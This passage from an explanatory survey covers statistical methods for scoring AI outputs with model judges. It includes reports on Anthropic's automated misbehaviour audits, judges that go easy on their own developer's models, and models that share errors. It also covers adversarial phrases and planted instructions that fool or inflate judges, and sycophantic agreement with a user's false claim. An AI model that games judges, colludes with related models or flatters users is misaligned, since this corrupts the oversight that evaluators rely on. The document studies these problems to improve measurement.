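| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.021 | 0.032 |

Even with the best weight, the weaker judge's 10,000 scores are worth only about 36 more answers from the lawyer, and the better judge's are worth about 324. Judging a million answers would barely change either figure, so money is better spent on a more accurate judge or more of the lawyer's time.

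### Combining many weak judges

Combining several judges is one way to get a more accurate one. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) asks whether a researcher with a checked sample should keep only the most accurate judges or use them all. Li uses four benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is known. They range from 350 pairs with 38 judges to 2,985 pairs with 104 judges. In each of 100 random splits, half the pairs served as the checked sample and the other half as the test.

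The method weights each judge's vote by log((*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1)), where *c* and *w* are the judge's right and wrong choices in the checked sample. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so its votes count in reverse and are as informative as those of a judge that is right 70% of the time. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time gets zero weight. The method then calibrates the pooled probabilities to fit how often each choice was right in the checked sample.

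Li scores the results by log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right choice), so lower is better. On JudgeBench, the smallest of the four, the five most accurate judges were right more often than the full panel before calibration (79.3% against 73.9%). After calibration, the full panel had the lower loss, 0.016 against 0.019. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five judges. Li concludes that researchers should not discard judges for low accuracy alone.

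The theory is sound, because an extra judge can't make the best possible prediction worse when the reliabilities are known exactly. But the measured losses look implausibly low. Each wrong choice has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 means at most 2.3% of choices were wrong. The same panel got 26% wrong before calibration. Calibration uses only the pooled probability for each pair, so it can move the cut-off between the two choices but adds no new information about which is right. On RewardBench 2, calibration cut the loss of a simple majority vote from 0.629, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss, to 0.021.

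A likely explanation is that nearly all the right choices are recorded under the same label, as they would be if the data always listed the better answer first. Calibration could then learn to favour that label regardless of the judges' verdicts. Shuffling the labels and repeating the experiment would show whether this happened. Until then, the results are weak evidence for keeping every judge.

A researcher can still combine judges within prediction-powered inference. A poor combination makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The researcher should set the judges' weights using different checked answers from those used for the final correction. Otherwise the judges will seem to agree with the lawyer more than they do.

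### Which answers to check

Prediction-powered inference depends on random sampling. If the lawyer checks only the conversations that look odd or that two judges disagree on, the average correction will describe those conversations, not the whole set. The lawyer can check some kinds of answer more than others, as long as the researcher sets the chances in advance and weights each correction by 1 divided by the chance of checking that answer.

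The lawyers should also score each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model wrote it. Every method here assumes the lawyers' scores are correct, so if they tend to favour confident replies, the full bias carries over into the estimate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows more choice in where the checked answers come from, because it needs only the judge's error rates. A researcher can in principle measure these rates once and reuse them for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing them assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers.

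### Judges whose errors differ between models

That assumption can fail in the comparisons that matter most. Suppose two models both wrongly give way in 50% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of those cases for both. Model A is blunt when it stands firm, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its firm replies. Model B opens with "That's a fair point" before standing firm, and the judge wrongly flags 30%. The judge therefore flags 50% of A's conversations and 60% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates leaves A at 50% and moves B to 62.5%, which widens the gap even though the true rates are equal.

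*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a constructed example. A student wants to know whether an instruction to write plainly improves an AI tool's feedback, and a judge scores the output with and without the instruction. The judge's scores correlate with length at 0.43, and plain writing is shorter, so the judge penalises the version the student hoped to show was better. The student then takes a random sample of 15 outputs from each version and scores them without knowing which version each came from. Correcting each version's judge scores with its own sample removes the judge's preference for length, even if the student never notices it. With only 15 outputs per version, however, the size of the correction is quite uncertain.

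The safe design is therefore to check a separate sample of answers for each model. If two models have true rates of 60% and 50%, checking 200 answers from each gives a standard error of 0.049 for the difference. Adding scores from a judge with 90% accuracy, weighted optimally, lowers the standard error to 0.030, which makes the ten-point difference clear.

Error rates can also vary within one model's answers, for example between short contracts and long ones. Prediction-powered inference accounts for this automatically if the checked sample is random, but the Rogan–Gladen correction does so only if the checked sample has the same mix of cases as the full set.

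### Rare behaviours

When the behaviour is rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. If a model does something in 1% of conversations, a judge with 90% accuracy on both kinds of case flags 10.8% of them, and only one flag in twelve is correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 1% rate only if the judge's specificity is known very precisely. Estimating specificity from about 200 checked answers gives a standard error of 0.021, which alone adds an error of about 2.6 percentage points to the corrected rate.

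*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this limit. A model judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labelled set, it caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. The correction gives a negative rate if the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs (3 in 94), and the researchers replaced negative rates with zero. If the judge flagged 5%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. But the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%, so the true rate of similar pairs could be zero.

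Missed cases are a separate problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction based on error rates can recover these defects, because the correction formula gives zero or less when the judge flags nothing.

Prediction-powered inference also helps little when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1%, an estimate from 200 checked answers alone has a standard error of 0.0070. Adding the judge at full weight (λ = 1) triples that error, and the best weight, about 0.08, lowers it only to 0.0068.

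The judge is more useful for deciding which answers to check. The lawyer can take 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones at random, and the researcher then combines the two rates:

share flagged × rate among checked flagged answers + share unflagged × rate among checked unflagged answers

This lowers the standard error to about 0.0042, which would otherwise require checking about 550 answers. But the lawyer will usually find no real cases among the 100 unflagged answers, and finding 0 in 100 is consistent with a rate as high as 3.7%. Since unflagged answers are 89% of the total, the missed cases alone could amount to 3.3% of all conversations. Ruling that out requires checking many more unflagged answers.

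### An automated behaviour audit

AI companies now use model judges on a large scale to look for rare and harmful behaviour. Anthropic (2025) released Petri in October of that year, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the user and the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Anthropic tested 14 models with it, using 111 starting instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a much larger audit of this kind.

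The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the tested model to misbehave, and routine requests. An investigator model acts out each scenario by writing the user's messages and either simulating tools or connecting the tested model to real ones on an isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try another approach. Two investigators, Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it trained only to be helpful, each ran the conversational scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 investigations per tested model. Some investigations contained dozens of conversations.

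Mythos 5 was also the judge. It scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, fraud and reckless use of tools, and Anthropic reports the average for each dimension with a 95% confidence interval. Nearly every transcript gets a score on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also counts towards the average for political propaganda. Anthropic therefore says the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and mainly useful for comparing models.

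A judge's uneven errors matter most in comparisons between models. In describing the audit, the card doesn't compare the judge's scores with people's, and the confidence intervals don't account for errors that the judge repeats across transcripts. The card does report a separate test of whether models grade more leniently when told that Claude wrote a transcript. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first model to show this bias since Claude Opus 4.7. This is a reason to be cautious about using it as the judge in a later audit that compares Claude with other companies' models.

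Anthropic has published a comparison with human scores for a related tool, Bloom, which writes many scenarios around a single behaviour that the user specifies. (Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now runs it on Petri's investigator and judge.) *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of 11 judge models with hand labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

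A high rank correlation doesn't show that the reported rates are right. Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. A judge that added two points to every score below 9 would rank transcripts almost as well, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to at least 7. Gupta and colleagues did find the best agreement at the two ends of the scale, and no pattern in the few large disagreements. But with 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, there are only three or four for each, too few to estimate a judge's error rates on any one behaviour.

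Bloom also passed a test that needs no human scores. The researchers used system prompts to give models ten odd habits, hid the prompts from the judge, and compared each model with its normal version. Bloom told the two versions apart for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often.

Some behaviours are too rare for an audit of this size to detect reliably. If a behaviour appeared in one investigation in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 investigations would have a 66% chance of missing it. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also lists gaps that more scenarios could fill, such as very long tasks, languages other than English and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Three weeks later, Anthropic's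 *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had expanded its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

Such an audit could add human scoring without changing anything else. People would score a random sample of each model's transcripts on a few important dimensions, then use those scores to correct the model's averages on those dimensions. Prediction-powered inference allows this because it works for average scores as well as yes-or-no rates. Reading would take the most time, since a single investigation can contain dozens of conversations.

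## Scoring when there are no correct answers to check against

Every correction in the previous section requires a sample of correctly scored answers, which sometimes doesn't exist. The researcher may have no lawyer to read the contracts, or thoughtful people may disagree about the correct score, as with tact in replies about family quarrels. The researcher can still have several judges score the same answers. If the judges' errors are independent, the researcher can work out how accurate each judge is from how often the judges agree with one another.

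### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges read the same conversations and decide whether the model gave way, and that it really did in half of them. Code a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and code the unknown truth *Y* in the same way. Assume also that each judge is equally accurate on real cases and on the others. If judge 1 has accuracy *p*₁ and casts the vote *J*₁, the product *J*₁*Y* is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is therefore

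*a*₁ = *p*₁ − (1 − *p*₁) = 2*p*₁ − 1

The researcher can't calculate this without knowing *Y*, but can calculate the average product of two judges' votes, which here is the correlation between them. Because *Y* × *Y* is always 1, *J*₁*J*₂ equals (*J*₁*Y*)(*J*₂*Y*). If the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

correlation between judges 1 and 2 = *a*₁*a*₂

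Judges with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% have *a* values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their votes therefore correlate at 0.24 (judges 1 and 2), 0.12 (judges 1 and 3) and 0.08 (judges 2 and 3). The researcher sees only these three correlations. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

*a*₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

So *a*₁ is 0.6, and judge 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. The same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the other two judges, without requiring the correct answer for any conversation.

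The correlations would be the same if every judge were wrong as often as it is now right, so the researcher has to assume that most judges do better than chance. The researcher also needs a lot of data when the judges are weak. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of judge 1's estimated accuracy is about 6 percentage points, mainly because the calculation divides by a correlation close to zero.

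### Judges that share errors

Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 are versions of the same model, and that both tend to mistake politeness for giving way. Their accuracies are still 70% and 60%, but they are both wrong in 20% of conversations instead of 12%. This raises the correlation between them from 0.08 to 0.40 and leaves the other two correlations unchanged. The calculation for judge 1 becomes

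*a*₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.072

which gives an accuracy of 63%. The estimates for judges 2 and 3 rise to 95% and 72%, so the best judge now looks like the worst.

Using these estimates would also make the final scores worse. If the judges' errors are independent, the best way to combine yes-or-no votes is to weight each by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Under the mistaken estimates, judge 2 gets more weight than the other two together, so the combined verdict always matches judge 2's and is right 70% of the time. A simple majority would be right 74% of the time, and judge 1 alone 80%.

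The shared error can't be detected from three correlations, because three accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth judge makes a check possible. The researcher splits the judges into two pairs and multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If judge 4 is 75% accurate and makes independent errors, the product should be 0.024 for every pairing. With the shared error, it is 0.12 when judge 2 is paired with judge 3. But if four equally accurate judges all share an error to the same degree, the check can't detect it, because all six correlations rise together and the products stay equal.

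Models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time.

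*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 among three models that determined the outcomes of prediction-market questions. By the formula for the effective number of questions, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using more capable models may not help, because two 2025 studies cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

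### The Dawid–Skene model

The three-judge calculation is a simple case of a general method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method handles any number of judges and categories, and allows a judge to be better at recognising some categories than others. It estimates a table of error rates for each judge without a checked sample. The table records how often the judge gives each rating to answers that truly belong in each category. For yes-or-no votes, it gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

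A program can start by treating the majority vote on each answer as the truth and counting how often each judge disagrees with it. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each answer, which gives accurate judges more influence. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing much. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization, or EM.

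The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true category is fixed. If a group of judges makes the same errors, their votes agree, so the program estimates low error rates for them and gives their votes more weight, just as it did for judge 2.

### Separating quality from what else judges have in common

One response is to include the shared error in the statistical model. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on one or more confounders, which are other features that affect many judges at once, such as length. With one confounder, a simplified version is

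score of judge *j* on answer *i* = *a*ⱼ*Q*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ*C*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *Q* is quality, *C* is the confounder, and *e* is the judge's own error. The values of *a* and *c* are how strongly the judge responds to each.

The program first separates direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, from hidden factors that affect many judges. It then has to identify the hidden factors, but many different sets of factors fit the correlations between pairs of judges equally well. To choose among them, one version of the method, CARE-SVD, assumes that the factors affect judges in unrelated patterns. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups with independent errors and averages the products of three scores, one from each group. These averages can determine the factors uniquely.

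Neither calculation shows which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume it is the strongest one, so if the judges respond more to length than to quality, the method will score length instead. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor when this assumption is in doubt, which again requires a checked sample, though perhaps a very small one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 sets of answers that people had already rated, using 11 to 20 small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) as judges. On each of the six sets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's average error was 5% to 33% smaller than that of a plain average of the judges. They report an overall reduction of 17%, but that figure comes almost entirely from one set with a much wider rating scale than the others.

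The other six sets required a choice between two labels or two answers. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched people's:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | CivilComments | PKU-Better | PKU-Safer | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55.1 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 54.6 | 73.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
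| CARE-Tensor | 56.4 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on four of the six sets, and by about 17 points on two of them. One would expect this if it had rewarded judges for sharing errors. CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six sets, but CARE-SVD beat it on only three, and a researcher without correct answers can't tell which version is doing better.

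The hidden factors also seem to capture real habits of the judges. On a set of peer reviews, one of these factors correlated at 0.49 with review length. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave judges wrong answers built from six symbols and phrases that tend to fool models. For "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. But for four of the six, CARE-Tensor still accepted between 37% and 50% of the wrong answers, so it removed only part of the shared error.

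### Unequal judges and few answers

Dawid–Skene also needs a lot of data, because every judge has its own error table. On a five-point scale each table has 25 cells, so five judges have 125. With only 50 answers, most of those cells contain almost no observations.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the tables with an item response model for ratings. Each answer has a position on a quality scale. Each judge, rather than each question, has a discrimination, along with four thresholds that separate the five ratings, so the model needs five numbers per judge instead of 25. A lenient judge has low thresholds, and a judge that rates at random has a discrimination near zero. The model initially assumes that some judges are nearly useless and gives them little influence unless the data suggest otherwise.

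Ahn compared the methods by how closely their rankings of answers matched those from human ratings. The five judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models. On all 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, the rank correlation was 0.556 for AGORA, 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for the plain average. On random subsets of 50 summaries, AGORA's correlation was 0.550, while Dawid–Skene's fell to 0.529, barely above the plain average at 0.526. AGORA's lead over Dawid–Skene also widened on small subsets of dialogue replies and translations. AGORA had a higher correlation than CARE in all these comparisons.

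The gain over a plain average depends on how unequal the judges are. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five judges from a pool of 14. With 50 answers, AGORA's mean advantage over the plain average was 0.008 for summaries, 0.003 for dialogue and close to zero for translations. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average for summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, but AGORA stayed above 0.54.

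A researcher can find out in advance whether weighting is likely to help. Ahn calculates each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. AGORA tended to improve more on the plain average when this ratio was larger (rank correlations of 0.73 for summaries and 0.61 for dialogue). When the ratio is small, the plain average works nearly as well.

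AGORA does not correct for errors that judges share. Like Dawid–Skene, it assumes that judges' errors are independent given the answer's quality, and Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work. In the three-judge example, it would also favour the two judges that make the same mistakes. The experiments compare it with human ratings and show that agreement tracked quality for these tasks, but a researcher measuring something new would not have that evidence.

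### Models that judge one another against written values

CARE and AGORA both estimate a quality score that people could in principle supply. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to traits on which reasonable judges may disagree, such as kindness. It takes a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a "constitution", a written list of criteria. One criterion for kindness is to prefer the response that seems to come from real caring "rather than performative concern".

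Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and then decides which answer better meets each criterion or declares a tie. It isn't told which models wrote the answers. It compares the answers in both orders, and if its choice reverses, the researchers record a tie.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties then summarizes the comparisons. It gives each language model two lists of numbers: a disposition, which describes its answers, and a judge lens, which describes how it judges other models' answers. The strength of model *j*'s answers, as judged by model *i*, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in *i*'s lens and *j*'s disposition. These strengths determine *T*ᵢⱼ, the probability that judge *i* would pick *j*'s answer as the best in the group.

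The last step weights the judges by their own standing. If *t*ⱼ is the final score of model *j*, then

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

Every score depends on all the others, so a program starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. For example, suppose models A and B each give A 50% of their trust, B 40% and C 10%, while C gives 20% to A, 20% to B and 60% to itself. C would score 0.27 if all three judges counted equally, but the formula gives it 0.20 because the low trust from A and B reduces the weight of C's trust in itself.

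This weighting assumes that a model whose answers fit the constitution better is also better at judging whether other answers do. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the trait. A kind model may well recognise kindness, but a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speech.

Eight models' scores for kindness ranged from 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1500 is average. This gap means that Gemini has about twice as much trust as Llama. The models' ratings of themselves differed from these scores. Grok 4 rated itself 7 out of 7 on every criterion and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight and came third.

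### Checking the consensus against people and facts

Chang and colleagues checked the method against seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, who each compared answers to about 50 questions. The researchers calculated how much trust each judge, human or model, placed in each of the eight models. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in these trust values. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. They conclude that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate each other's.

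The figure for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without these seven zeros it is about 0.37, so the people were closer to the models than to one another. This doesn't show that the models understand kindness better than people do, because each person made only a few hundred comparisons. The resulting noise affects both sides of the distance between two people, but only one side of the distance between a person and a model. A judge that trusted all eight models equally might also be fairly close to everyone, so it would make a useful baseline.

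Another test used questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, then judged which of two models' answers was right without seeing the answer key. The ranking based on these judgments put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their true accuracy (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.77). Agreement was weaker near the top, where the third most accurate model came eighth.

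The science test shows that models' judgments of one another can contain a lot of information about accuracy. It is a weaker test of the weighting, because the most trusted model's judgments counted only 1.6 times as much as the least trusted model's, and equal weights would probably have produced a similar ranking. It also can't show that the method works for kindness. Models that know more science agree because they reach the same correct answers, but models may agree about kindness because their developers trained them to favour the same tone.

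Judges that favour one another can also raise their own scores. Chang and colleagues told copies of one model to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as the researchers added more of them, even though the copies didn't always follow the instructions. Even without such instructions, models from one developer may share a style that they all prefer, which would raise their scores in much the same way.

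### When judges differ in values

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign that some judge is wrong. But when judges score a value such as kindness, two of them may read the answers carefully and still disagree because they want different things. Suppose that six judges think it kinder to reassure a worried user and four think it kinder to be frank. They agree on half the answers and split six to four on the rest. Dawid–Skene would estimate that the six are always right and the four are right half the time, which is no better than chance. It would therefore give the four no influence and score the split answers as if all ten judges had preferred reassurance.

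EigenBench's judge lenses show that such differences can be systematic. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had a single model play 20 historical figures and judge kindness using the same constitution. The lenses fell along a line from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. There is no reason to call either end more accurate.

A consensus score therefore depends on the judges as well as the models they judge, and a different group of judges can produce a different ranking. With four models as judges, Grok 4 scored 1501 for kindness and GPT-4.1 scored 1482. After Chang and colleagues added two Claude models, Grok 4 scored 1478 and GPT-4.1 scored 1487. The changes are small, but they reversed the order of the two models even though neither model's answers had become more or less kind.

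Reporting how the judges divide is more informative than giving only one score. If they form two groups, the researcher can give a score for each and say which judges belong to it. To combine the scores, the researcher has to decide how much each group should count, which cannot be determined by analyzing the votes. Chang and colleagues show one way to make this decision openly, by adding human judges and fixing their share of the influence in advance.

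### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A method that starts from agreement will usually fail when most judges get the answer wrong. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer earns a higher score if it is more common than people predicted. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same information to choose between answers, by picking the one that is "surprisingly popular".

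Suppose that 60% of people say the capital of Australia is Sydney and 40% say Canberra. Those who say Sydney see no reason for doubt and predict that 85% of people will agree. Those who say Canberra know that the mistake is common and predict that 70% of people will say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70%, or 79%, which leaves 21% for Canberra. Canberra actually gets 40% of the votes, so the rule picks Canberra.

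The rule works here because people who know the right answer also know about the popular mistake, while people who make the mistake don't know about the right answer. If everyone makes the mistake, nobody's answers contain the information needed to correct it. For questions of value, the rule can reveal that a view is more common than people think, but that doesn't make the view correct.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the surprisingly popular rule on language models. They calculated from past answers how often one model chooses an option when another model has chosen a given option, rather than asking the models for predictions. In a simulation of four models answering two-option questions with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a majority vote. Ai and colleagues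 explain that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct.

However, their theory assumes that every model does at least as well as guessing on every question and that all wrong options are equally attractive. This excludes the popular mistakes that the rule was designed for. Such mistakes do seem to occur, since models that failed the Colombian law questions mostly picked the same wrong option. The simulation therefore shows that the rule doesn't help when errors are independent, but not whether it would help when they aren't.

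Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse rule, which uses the predictions that would follow if each model had given a different answer. It favours models whose answers predict one another's. In their example, two models are always right and two guess at random. If the vote splits two against two, the inverse rule picks the correct answer because the two models giving it always agree. On three real datasets with four fairly strong models, it beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. But two models that make all the same mistakes also always agree, so the inverse rule can't distinguish them from two models that make none.

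### Logical consistency between answers

A researcher can also find errors without comparing judges, by asking one model several questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The model must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it answers 40%, the researcher knows before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which.

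The approach works even on systems that are better than any human expert. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, should evaluate a position the same way before and after a forced move. Its evaluation also shouldn't change when the board is rotated, if direction doesn't matter in that position. It was usually consistent, but on 0.09% of 200,000 such boards, its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A beginner can see that at least one of those evaluations must be badly wrong without knowing the correct evaluation.

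Fluri and colleagues found more frequent errors in language models' forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's were off by more than 20 percentage points for 11% of questions. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 5% of cases, it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

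An inconsistency can also come from random variation between runs, so the researcher should first average several runs of each question. Fluri and colleagues took medians over repeated runs and estimated that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large differences between rewordings of the same question.

A model can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. A model that gives every event a 50% chance perfectly satisfies the rule about events and their opposites, and a model that consistently overrates Argentina will pass the World Cup check. The checks miss these shared errors because the errors affect all the related answers in a compatible way.

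Consistency can still be a useful clue to accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They compared this measure with the accuracy of forecasts about events that happened after the models' training but whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Across forecasters, some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while others had little relation to it.

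That relationship did not hold when the researchers tried to use it to improve forecasts. They built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until the answers were consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the rules they had chosen, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore better evidence about a model that nobody has adjusted to pass the checks.

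The same checks apply to judges, including judges of values. A judge shouldn't change its preference when two answers swap places, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it shouldn't prefer C to A. Passing both checks doesn't show that a judge's preferences are right, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would also pass. Chang and colleagues tested five small models on both checks. When the models wrote a comment on each answer before comparing them, the share of preferences that depended on order fell from 21–45% to 15–28%, and the share of circular preferences fell from 5–15% to 3–6%.

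## Estimating goals and preferences from many choices

Researchers can also check for circular preferences among outcomes in the world instead of answers. If a model's preferences among outcomes are almost never circular, its choices begin to look like those of something with a goal. Researchers can define a goal as an ordering of outcomes that predicts the model's choices across situations, without settling what goes on inside the model.

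Suppose a model ranks "the user is pleased" above "the user is correctly informed". If that ranking reflects a goal, it should predict the model's behavior across different tasks. The model should agree with a user who wrongly suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, overpraise a weak essay, and leave bad news out of a summary. If it only drops its answer whenever a user objects, it has a habit of answering that way rather than a broader goal. A model's statement that it values accuracy is also an answer, and it may or may not predict the model's other answers.

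A habit, such as picking the option labeled B or the longer option, usually depends on the form of the question, so it persists when the researcher changes only the outcomes. A goal should persist when the same outcomes are presented in a different form.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such orderings in 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They assembled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, some trivial ("You receive a kayak") and others momentous ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation").

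In each prompt, the researchers showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. They ran each prompt ten times with random sampling on, then swapped the two outcomes and ran it again. They measured the preference for each pair as the share of runs in which the model chose a given outcome, averaged over both orders.

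Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so ten runs of each would take more than a million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, in rounds:

1. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted Thurstone's formula, which gives each outcome a mean utility and a standard deviation.
2. They looked for new pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.
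3. They asked the model about a batch of these pairs, fitted the utilities again, and returned to step 2.

As with adaptively chosen questions, comparisons are most informative when their results are least predictable. For the same number of questions, this procedure gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

Finally, the researchers used the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit. If the model's choices follow a single ordering, the utilities should predict its choices on these pairs too.

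### Consistency in larger models

Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose steadily with model size. A later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), gives exact figures for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four domains: people of different religions, animal species, people of different countries, and political policies. The 28 rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

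Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models were also more consistent about lotteries. The utility of a lottery, estimated from the model's choices, was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes.

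These results rule out large models answering such questions at random, but they are weaker evidence against the models following a simple habit, such as always choosing the longer description. A model with that habit would never produce a circular triple, and its fitted utilities would predict held-out pairs almost perfectly. Zhou and Ackerman checked whether saving more members of a group always had a higher utility than saving fewer, and found an almost perfect correlation (0.9998). This supports the fit, but a model that always chose the larger number would also pass the check.

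Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data caused this. Overlapping data could have given the models similar values or similar habits, and the correlation between their utilities would look the same either way.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, compared every pair of scenarios instead of selecting pairs adaptively. The study began with 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching, which education experts had drawn up and rated. For each principle there were three scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. These 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth put each pair to GPT-5.1 ten times in German, five times in each order, which took 102,960 calls. At one call per second, that many calls take about 29 hours. Twice as many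 scenarios would take almost five days, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of scenarios.

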